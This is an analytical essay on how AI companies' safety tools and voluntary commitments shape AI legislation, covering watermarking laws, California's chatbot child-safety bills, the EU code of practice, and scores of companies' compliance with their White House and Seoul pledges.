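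When a law exempts open-source models, developers can benefit from a loose definition of "open source". Meta describes its Llama models as open source, although critics dispute this, and a developer can release weights while keeping its training data secret. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Yew and colleagues compare the risk of an exemption being misused to whaling, where Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

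An exemption for open models may also apply most broadly to the models that developers can control least. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy, OpenAI (2024) pointed out that anyone who has a model's weights can often remove its safeguards. OpenAI thought this had limited consequences for the models of the time, but might matter if a later model posed severe risks.

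Alignment techniques aim to make a model behave as people want. In the most common one, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers use its predictions to adjust the first model. Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaces much of the human judgment with a model that checks answers against written principles. Companies present such automation as safer and more efficient. Yew and Judge argue that it also draws regulators' attention away from the workers who label the data and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

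The argument that safety tools change what the law covers has the weakest evidence of the cases considered here. The main evidence is that the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Constitutional AI "ensures" that a system follows its rules. An official accepted a company's description too readily, but no rule changed. The description was too strong. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, explain that people rank a model's answers incompletely or inconsistently, that a second model trained on those rankings may learn the wrong lesson from them, and that nobody can cover every harmful thing a general-purpose model might do.

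### The argument from a "nascent" science

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Companies use them in if-then commitments, promising to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Yew and Judge see a circular argument here. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous enough to trigger their own safeguards but too "nascent" for binding law. The natural remedy is more research, which companies help to pay for and which then makes the voluntary system more credible. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to a fund for independent safety researchers, and Meta has given grants to university staff who design new tests.

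Companies also gain influence over what counts as a good test when evaluators rely on AI experts, many of whom work for those companies. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* recommended that evaluators design their tests in close cooperation with AI experts. This is sensible advice, since an evaluator who doesn't know how to get the best out of a model may underestimate what it can do.

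The letters and comments that Yew and Judge quote only partly support their argument. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI did call the science of risk evaluation "nascent", and it strongly supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute. Yew and Judge date the comment to 2023, the year in its docket number, but OpenAI submitted it in March 2024. Nine months earlier, however, in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), OpenAI had supported developing registration and licensing requirements for the most capable future models, and suggested that licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment. The two consultations covered different questions, so OpenAI may not have changed its mind, but its 2023 comment is hard to read as a plea for voluntary rules alone.

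Anthropic's remark about not legislating "too prescriptively, too early" also reads differently in context. Amodei made it in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom about SB 1047 on 21 August, in a list of the bill's benefits (Anthropic, 2024). He argued that because the field was immature, it was also valuable to push companies to invest in safety science, which he thought the bill would do. He judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

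An earlier letter is better evidence for Yew and Judge's argument. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told a California Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as it stood. The bill would have let the state sue a developer over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred. Anthropic objected that "AI safety is a nascent field" and that officials might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It cited its own voluntary framework, which senior staff had spent months drafting and which still had many ambiguities when the company first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted the state to require developers to publish a safety plan, but not to prescribe or enforce what was in it.

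A test might be good enough for a company's own policy but not for a law, so the circular argument is less contradictory than it sounds. A company can revise its policy as soon as a test proves misleading, whereas a legislature may take years to correct a statute, and developers would meanwhile have to run a bad test to avoid a fine. But this is only a reason to keep particular tests out of the statute. Legislators could still require developers to test, publish the results and let an outsider check them, and Amodei himself proposed third-party auditors and procedural requirements as ways to keep a law adaptable.

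Others have used the same premise to call for faster government action. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) said that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI, and gave this as a reason to build an auditing framework that government agencies could use. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2023) urged officials to act even though accountability mechanisms were "relatively nascent". Whether the argument opposes regulation depends on what the speaker wants done while the science matures.

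It also depends on when the speaker thinks the science will be mature enough. Amodei suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, a window that opened in August 2026. His company had already endorsed a more flexible law, California's SB 53, in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Others set no date. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, complained that parts of the EU's draft code were inconsistent with "ecosystem readiness". An objection like that can be repeated indefinitely unless somebody specifies what would count as readiness.

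Few of the safety papers that leading AI companies publish are about safety evaluations, which suggests that legislators who wait for companies to finish the science may wait a long time. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Only nine were about safety evaluations, while 31 were about better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful to customers. The count doesn't prove that companies neglect evaluations, because it leaves out unpublished work and companies have good reasons not to publish some tests.

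### When a rule relies on a weak test

The tests really are weak, and critics of the "nascent" argument still have to address that. Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 10,000 random prompts and gets no harmful replies. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If users send 100 million similar prompts a day, that allows for up to about 30,000 harmful replies. Even this estimate assumes that users behave like the tester, but attackers deliberately behave differently. Spelda and Stritecky draw a general comparison with ordinary software, which has too many possible paths to test them all, so any claim about overall reliability is a prediction.

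*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions, does not indicate how the model will perform after release. Policymakers often treat these benchmarks like crash tests for cars, which the paper considers a mistake. If a law made a benchmark score sufficient proof of safety, a developer could release a dangerous model that had passed the test and still have a legal defence. So legislators could weaken a law by adopting a company's tool too eagerly, even if nobody had lobbied for it.

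A weak test may still be worth requiring if the law treats its result as one piece of evidence. If testers find a dangerous capability, they know the model has it, and a duty to report it can apply even if the test misses others. A weak test becomes a problem when passing it excuses the developer from further duties.

### Toolkits that companies give away

Some companies give away safety software. This could influence rules less visibly than a consultation response, because a tool that is already widely used is an obvious basis for a standard.

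| Toolkit | What goes in | What comes out | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta), an open-weight content filter | A prompt or a chatbot's reply, with a list of hazard categories | A label of "safe" or "unsafe", and any categories breached | Developers building chatbots |
| PyRIT (Microsoft), red-teaming software | A system to attack, a set of prompts or a goal, and a way to score replies | A record of the attacks, replies and scores | Security teams, including Microsoft's own |
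| FLARE (NVIDIA), federated learning software | A model, and data that stay with each participant | One shared model | Hospitals and other organisations that cannot pool data |

The EU AI Act doesn't name any of these products, but it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and to evaluate their models with standardised tools that reflect the state of the art. A popular free tool could influence what experts regard as the state of the art, even though no legislator chose it.

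Something similar has happened in an industry standard, the AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics. An early version used Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta, which also develops models, to judge whether models' replies were safe. Meta later based Llama Guard's hazard categories on those of MLCommons. This shows how a tool can enter a standard, but a legislature would still have to adopt the standard before anyone had a legal duty to meet it.

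Free toolkits may also make stricter rules easier to pass, because a small firm that can download a filter and a set of test attacks has less reason to complain that a testing requirement would ruin it. But a company that gives away a filter with its model can argue that whoever failed to switch the filter on is responsible for any harm. There is little evidence for either effect.

Such filters offer real but incomplete protection. Spelda and Stritecky cite a mathematical proof that no filter can correctly judge every possible output, and evidence that filters on prompts and replies can make a model harder to attack. A regulator could reasonably recommend a filter on that evidence, but not treat having one as proof that a chatbot is safe.

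### Evidence that a tool changed a rule

Yew and Judge document what companies asked for and how they justified it, but do not show that the companies succeeded. Good evidence of avoidance would be a court or regulator accepting that a technique put some data outside a law, or records showing that a company stopped performing a legal duty after adopting the technique. Good evidence of change would combine a draft rule, a request that relied on the tool, a matching revision, and an official explanation citing the tool as the reason.

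Google's consultation response on the AI Act asked for an open-source exemption and an exemption for privacy-enhancing technologies. The final Act explicitly includes only the first, so the response alone does not show what Google obtained. The Act's preamble justifies the open-source exemption by reference to innovation, as Google did. But many others also wanted this exemption, so how much Google influenced it is unknown. Yew and Judge note that the Act's duty to summarise training data makes allowance for trade secrets, but this is a different protection from the one Google sought.

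The match is closer for SB 1047. In a letter, Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the bill's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to narrow enforcement before harm. Legislators removed the Division and substantially narrowed the enforcement, though they gave some of the Division's powers to another agency. By Anthropic's account, they adopted many of its amendments and rejected many others. This is good evidence that Anthropic affected the text, but weaker evidence that its safety framework did, because the letter also offered support for the bill if legislators made all the changes.

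Larger studies give little support to the idea that companies influence rules by flooding officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for comment length, it found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture the process through public comments alone. However, they measured what people submitted, not what officials did with it, and companies can also try to influence a rule by asking for a meeting.

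Even an official citation may be weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it and protect the rule from a legal challenge. To find out whether a tool changed a law, a researcher has to compare successive drafts. This is easier for watermarks and parental controls than for most tools, because companies were releasing them while legislators were drafting rules on the same subjects.

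## Two cases where company tools met legislation: AI labels and child safety

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or provenance data for the sound and images their systems generate, and a way for people to check whether a company's own system had made a file. Neither the United States nor the EU required any of this at the time. By the end of 2026 both California and the EU did, and the successive drafts of their laws show fairly well what legislators kept.

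### How the marks work and how they fail

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to its output for a matching detector to find. Google introduced its version, SynthID, in August 2023. In an image, SynthID changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice. In text, the pattern has to be in the choice of words.

Very short texts are hard to watermark reliably. In a simplified text watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each point in the text, and the model picks words from one half (the favoured words) more often. Ordinary writing of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, while watermarked writing might contain 130. Unmarked text would reach 130 by chance less than once in 50,000 tries. In a text of 20 words, the same preference gives 13 favoured words instead of 10, and unmarked text reaches 13 about 13 percent of the time.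 The EU's code of practice on marking requires a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), according to the law firm Freshfields.

Signed provenance data are a record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. Software that follows the standard records what made the file and when, calculates a short code from the file's contents, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key. If somebody alters the file, the code no longer matches. TechInformed explains that C2PA therefore makes tampering evident but doesn't stop people from removing the record. They can delete it or take a screenshot, which doesn't include it.

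A watermark is part of the picture, so it may survive when the attached record doesn't. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a bill, warns that screenshot tools, file compression and editing software can strip watermarks fairly easily. People can also fake them. For example, someone can make a genuine photograph look artificial by running it through an image generator that changes nothing except to add a watermark. A missing watermark proves little, since some generators don't add one.

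The two techniques can make up for each other's weaknesses. A watermark can point to a copy of the signed record stored elsewhere, so a detector can retrieve the copy even if someone has deleted the original. The EU's code relies on a similar combination. Its drafters concluded that no single technique could meet all four of the law's requirements, so they expect at least two layers of marking for most content (DLA Piper, 2026).

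### California's AI Transparency Act

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 942 in January 2024, and the governor signed it on 19 September, according to BillTrack50 (2024). It applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942* shows that an early version would have required companies to provide a detection tool for text as well as for images, video and audio. Legislators later dropped text, which left the law covering the same kinds of content as the White House pledge. Text is also harder to mark, so this doesn't prove that they followed the pledge.

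| | White House pledge, 2023 | SB 942 as signed, 2024 | California law since September 2026 | EU law and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Audio and images | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text |
| Hidden mark | Watermark or provenance data | Required, naming the provider, system and time | Also shows whether AI created or altered the content | Required; the code expects two layers for most content |
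| Visible label | No promise | Company must offer it | No duty | Publishers must label deepfakes and some text |
| Checking tool | For the company's own content | Free, for its own content | Free; may be a third party's | Free, and interoperable by February 2027 |
| Who must comply | Companies that signed | Generators with over a million monthly users | Any publicly accessible generator | Any provider in the EU market |
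| Maximum penalty | None | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Usually the same | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |

California took both the hidden mark and the checking tool from existing practice. It added a list of what the mark must contain, a duty to offer a visible label, and a penalty. The penalty is small for a large company, at $150,000 for a violation lasting 30 days.

The law was due to start on 1 January 2026. A second bill, AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, delayed it until 2 August 2026 to align it with the EU AI Act, as LexBlog explains. AB 853 also requires large online platforms to detect provenance data from 2027 and makers of cameras and phones to include it from 2028. Senators had earlier removed several of the duties proposed for platforms and device makers, according to the California Legislature's *AB 853* (2025).

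A third bill, SB 1000, rewrote the law on 30 September 2026, 59 days after it took effect. The final text removes the duty to offer a visible label (CalMatters, 2026). Becker argued that visible labels encourage people to assume that anything unlabelled is genuine. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the end of what it called "unfeasible" labelling. It is hard to make a visible label that nobody can crop out, although printing one on a picture is easy. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change because a visible label is the quickest way for an ordinary person to learn where a picture came from.

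SB 1000 also bars lawsuits filed before it took effect if the conduct would be legal under the new text. A company that never offered a visible label during those 59 days therefore faces little legal risk.

But SB 1000 also broadened the law by dropping the million-user threshold, so small developers must now mark their content. They may send users to another company's checking tool, which lowers their costs. Marks must comply with widely recognised industry standards or be interoperable with them. This gives a legal role to whatever format the industry adopts, and large companies have had most of the influence over that format.

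Legislators delayed the duties for assistive technology until 2029. Disability Rights California had pointed out that some people with motor neurone disease or cerebral palsy speak through AI voices, and that the law might require their own words to be labelled as synthetic. Becker worried that an outright exemption would help people evade the law, so the final version adds a $50,000 penalty for falsely presenting a product as assistive.

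Becker defended these changes partly by saying that some marking methods were still in their "nascency". Companies had used almost the same word about safety tests when arguing against binding rules, but Becker was defending adjustments to a law that stayed in force.

### The EU's rule and its code of practice

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes but did not require the makers of generators to mark their output. Negotiators later added a marking requirement, now Article 50(2). The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Article 50(4) places a separate duty on those who publish deepfakes, or who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest without human review.

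A voluntary code fills in the details. Six independent experts drafted it, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with Article 50, while others have to show compliance some other way. The first draft appeared in December 2025 and the final one on 10 June 2026.

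The code requires signatories to sign and timestamp metadata securely. It names no product, but the news industry's standards body, IPTC (2026), thinks C2PA is the only technology that fits. A standard that companies had adopted voluntarily thus became the obvious way to comply with a binding law. California's law may also have influenced the European rules. The code's working group chairs said it had played an "instrumental role" in defining them, in a statement published in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). Statements in a senator's press release tend to be complimentary, but the two sets of rules do resemble each other.

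The drafters weakened several requirements. The National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* lists measures that were mandatory in the first draft and optional in the last, including forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in unmarked content, and a function for adding visible marks. According to the final code, forensic detection isn't yet mature enough to meet the law's standard.

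Legislators also delayed Article 50(2) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2026, but only for systems already on the market. An earlier proposal, noted by Mondaq, would have paused it until 2 February 2027. The final amendment came into force six days before the original deadline.

The European Commission (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and many smaller firms signed the code. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) ties the decision to Google's work on C2PA and SynthID, and says Google is working with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others to spread interoperable watermarks based on SynthID. Google could gain if regulators came to treat its system as the standard. However, it also complained that more regulation might burden companies and that overlapping labels might confuse people. Meta said much the same, according to PPC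 Land (2026). Both companies accepted a rule that resembled their own tools but were warier of extra labels.

The EU rule also covered text, which the pledge had left out. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark Claude's text as the new duties took effect. This is reasonable evidence that the law changed a company's conduct rather than just requiring what it already did.

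The benefit to the public is less certain. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a company can comply with Article 50(2) while a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The separate duty to label deepfakes helps only if whoever posts one obeys it. Otherwise, a hidden mark becomes useful to viewers once platforms read it and show the result. California will require large platforms to do this from January 2027.

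### Lawsuits, then parental controls

California senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243, on companion chatbots, in January 2025. The law defines these as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, a definition that may cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three months earlier, Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an attachment to one of its characters. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

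Pressure on the companies then rose quickly. The FTC opened an inquiry into seven of them in September, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. On 16 September, Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified before a US Senate subcommittee, and OpenAI announced the same day that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. The company released parental controls at the end of the month. By then, SB 243 was eight months old and had passed the legislature.

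ChatGPT's parental controls link a parent's account to a teenager's. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory of earlier conversations, and disable voice or image features. OpenAI may also alert the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The controls apply only if a parent sets them up and the teenager accepts the link, and a teenager can avoid them by using a different account.

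Age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out more widely in January 2026, is meant to reach teenagers whose parents have done nothing. The system uses signals such as the account's age and when the user is active, and applies stricter settings if it estimates that the user is under 18. Adults wrongly classified as under 18 can prove their age.

Such a system mistakes some adults for minors and some minors for adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system correctly identifies 90 percent of them but also classifies 5 percent of adults as minors, it would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and treat 10 minors as adults. If OpenAI tuned it to catch more minors, it would restrict more adults too.

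Independent evidence on how well either measure works is scarce. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reports that a watchdog group found chatbots giving children dangerous advice about drugs, alcohol and eating disorders. The group did that research before OpenAI released the controls, so it shows why they were needed but not whether they work. Legislators in 2025 therefore had little basis for treating the controls as a substitute for a law.

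### The bill the governor signed and the one he vetoed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

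In some respects SB 243 was weaker than what OpenAI already offered, since it didn't require companies to provide parental controls or try to find out users' ages. Some of its duties also applied only to users a company knew were minors. This gave companies a reason not to estimate ages, because doing so might bring duties they could otherwise avoid.

James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law a "Nothing Burger" and blamed pressure from large technology companies. His group had co-sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have banned companies from offering anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, acting out erotic scenes or putting flattery above the truth. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*.

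Newsom vetoed AB 1064. His veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), doesn't mention any company's tools, so it gives no evidence that OpenAI's new controls forestalled the bill. His two main reasons were that he had just signed SB 243 and that AB 1064 might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

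In its letter, led by the trade group CCIA, the industry also argued that the bill would amount to a ban. It reasoned that any general chatbot might foreseeably give weight-loss advice that harms a user with an eating disorder, so a company could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. This argument about feasibility didn't depend on whether companies already had adequate safeguards. It was a serious argument, because testing can prove little about a chatbot.

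The controls may still have mattered, because a governor who has just seen companies announce new protections may feel less need for a drastic law. Technology groups also lobbied aggressively on both bills, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025). But the documented reason for rejecting the stricter bill was a milder law, not a voluntary measure.

### From ballot measure to Adam's Law

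Rather than wait for Newsom's promised bill, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure on 22 October 2025 that would have let Californians vote directly on much of AB 1064, with independent safety audits added (Jenner & Block, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). OpenAI then proposed a rival measure that largely reflected existing law. Under both measures, whichever won more votes would prevail (CalMatters, 2026), so OpenAI's could have blocked the stricter one even if a majority of voters had approved both.

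On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require companies to use technology to identify children, would give parents control over their children's use of AI, and would ban advertising aimed at children. OpenAI was now supporting a compulsory version of the protections it had recently introduced. In March a coalition of advocacy groups urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a member of the coalition, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. The coalition also objected to letting a company write the rules for harms it was accused of causing.

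OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the ballot measure effort. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) states that the bill and a parallel one sought to build on the measure's framework. Newsom signed SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027.

| | OpenAI's parental controls | SB 243 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
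| Which children | Those with a linked parent account | For some duties, those the company knows are minors | Those whom an age check identifies, or else all users receive the protections |
| Time limits | Quiet hours, if a parent sets them | Reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes this |
| Memory | Parent can turn it off | No rule | Off by default, with some allowance from age 16 |
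| Suicide risk | Possible alert to the parent | Protocol and crisis referral | Also a parent alert or a direct connection to a helpline, if the threat is imminent |
| Outside check | None | Annual report to a state office | Independent audit |

SB 1119 turns optional settings into defaults that only a parent can change. This matters because OpenAI's controls put most of the burden on parents, and those who never open the settings get no benefit. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, also removes companies' incentive to avoid learning users' ages. A company must either rely first on age information from the user's device or app store, or protect everyone as if they were children. The text doesn't adopt OpenAI's method of guessing age from behaviour.

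Legislators loosened the June version's rule on notifying parents and tightened its rule on push notifications. The June version would have required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. The final law requires action only when there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and the company can connect the child to a helpline instead of telling the parent. It also requires companies to turn push notifications off by default at all times, whereas the June version would have banned them only during certain hours.

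A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive. The American Innovators Network argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on startups. OpenAI had already built linked accounts and age prediction, so it would have to spend less to comply than a new competitor would. Economists expect this pattern when a firm wants to raise rivals' costs, though nothing in the bill's history shows that OpenAI wanted to do so.

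### Comparing the two cases

The labelling tools came before the main bills. C2PA was three years old when California took up SB 942, and SynthID had appeared the previous summer. OpenAI's parental controls came after SB 243 was introduced and within weeks of a lawsuit, so the threat of regulation may well have helped prompt them. The lawsuits also drew public attention to the bill, which makes it hard to say how much the controls affected what legislators did.

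The final labelling rules are close to what companies had already built, but add penalties and cover more companies. California's final rule is weaker on visible labels than the version it first passed. The state's 2025 chatbot law was weaker than AB 1064 and, in places, than OpenAI's own tools, while the 2026 law goes well beyond those tools. OpenAI's first ballot measure would have left the rules roughly unchanged, but a much stricter law passed within a year, so if the company hoped to prevent one, it failed.

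AB 1064 would have required that a chatbot not be foreseeably capable of certain harms. SB 1119 is still milder in this respect, because it requires particular features and "reasonable measures" to prevent those harms, so a company whose chatbot causes them anyway may not have broken the law. The labelling rules similarly require durable marks only as far as is technically feasible. Legislators could require linked accounts and signed metadata with some confidence because companies had already built them, but nobody had built a chatbot that could be relied on never to flatter a lonely teenager.

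## Whether companies keep their safety commitments

A pledge may reduce demand for a law as soon as companies announce it, but it protects people only if the companies keep it. Researchers can count what companies have published about their safety work but can rarely see the work itself, so their scores measure openness better than safety.

### The eight White House commitments

Seven companies made the White House commitments, a set of eight promises, in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. A group of researchers later scored the 16 companies on each promise, and the table shows the average scores.

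| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders test models for risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | 53% |
| 3. Weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff | 17% |
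| 4. Outside reports | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| 5. Provenance | Mark AI-generated audio and images, and let people check them | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish models' capabilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| 7. Research | Study bias, privacy and other risks to society | 55% |
| 8. Social benefits | Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

The Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called these commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. They last until regulation covers the same issues, without specifying whose regulation counts, so a company could argue that a state or European law had released it. The commitments remained after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive law to replace them, so what was meant as a stopgap has now lasted more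 than three years.

Some of the promises covered less than they appeared to. Where the July text referred to particular models, it meant only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. A company that never built such a model had no obligations under those promises. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies also promised to test their models but did not say what they would do about the results. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the pledges set no process for deciding whether to release a model after red-teaming. A company could find a dangerous capability, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. Fortune (2023) reported that the pledges also did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

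### Scoring 16 companies

The scores come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. The three indicators for weight security, for example, are whether the company stores model weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

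Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

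The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises better matched what the first group already did. If so, some of the high scores reflect work the companies would have done without a pledge. For example, all 16 companies earned the point for reporting a model's capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway.

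Weight security had the lowest average, at 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The figure in the paper's results section is 22.9 percent, because Palantir has full marks in the tables but is listed among the zeros in the text.) The low scores are surprising, given how much a developer could lose if somebody stole its model. The most likely explanation is that companies say little about their security because the details could help a thief.

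A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. If companies had privately done half of what the researchers found no evidence for, the true average would be about 77 percent, though nobody outside the companies can tell whether that estimate is too high.

Some of the scoring is generous too. Companies that make no images or audio got full credit for marking them, which raised the average provenance score to 92 percent. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84 percent. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got credit for joining a safety forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show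 an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

An earlier check found the same weakness in how companies carried out their promises. For Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the first year. He thought most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The promise was worded so loosely that this arguably complied.

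### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises, and four more had joined them by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) required each company to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. A company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. Companies would choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". They could change their approach later, but promised to publish their reasons.

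A promise to publish a document by a set date is easy to check, and 12 of the 20 companies kept theirs. More than half of the frameworks known by November 2025 had appeared that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, as Wildeford noted in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. They probably would not all have done so then without the Seoul deadline, so this is fairly good evidence that a pledge changed what companies did.

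The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They faced no penalty. In July 2026, more than two years after the companies signed, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still urging two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), to publish one.

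### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent.

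Wang and colleagues, who gave OpenAI 83 percent on the White House promises, checked whether a company had shown any adequate evidence of doing what it said. Stelling and colleagues compared a company's written policy with an ideal that no AI company has met, so OpenAI's 33 percent here doesn't mean that its conduct had deteriorated. They also work for SaferAI, a group that helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

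A company could score an estimated 54 percent by copying the best practice of its peers on every point. The gap between the score from copying and the median score was widest in governance, where copying would bring a company to 75 percent but the median was 20. Seven of the 12 frameworks had no provision for internal audit. Appointing an auditor requires no new science, so the companies' argument that safety science is too immature for strict rules does not apply to it.

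The frameworks also leave the important decisions to the companies. Under most of them, the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept, because an outsider can't tell from words like "severe" when a company has crossed the line. Commitments this loose are hard to break, and nobody can show that a company has kept them.

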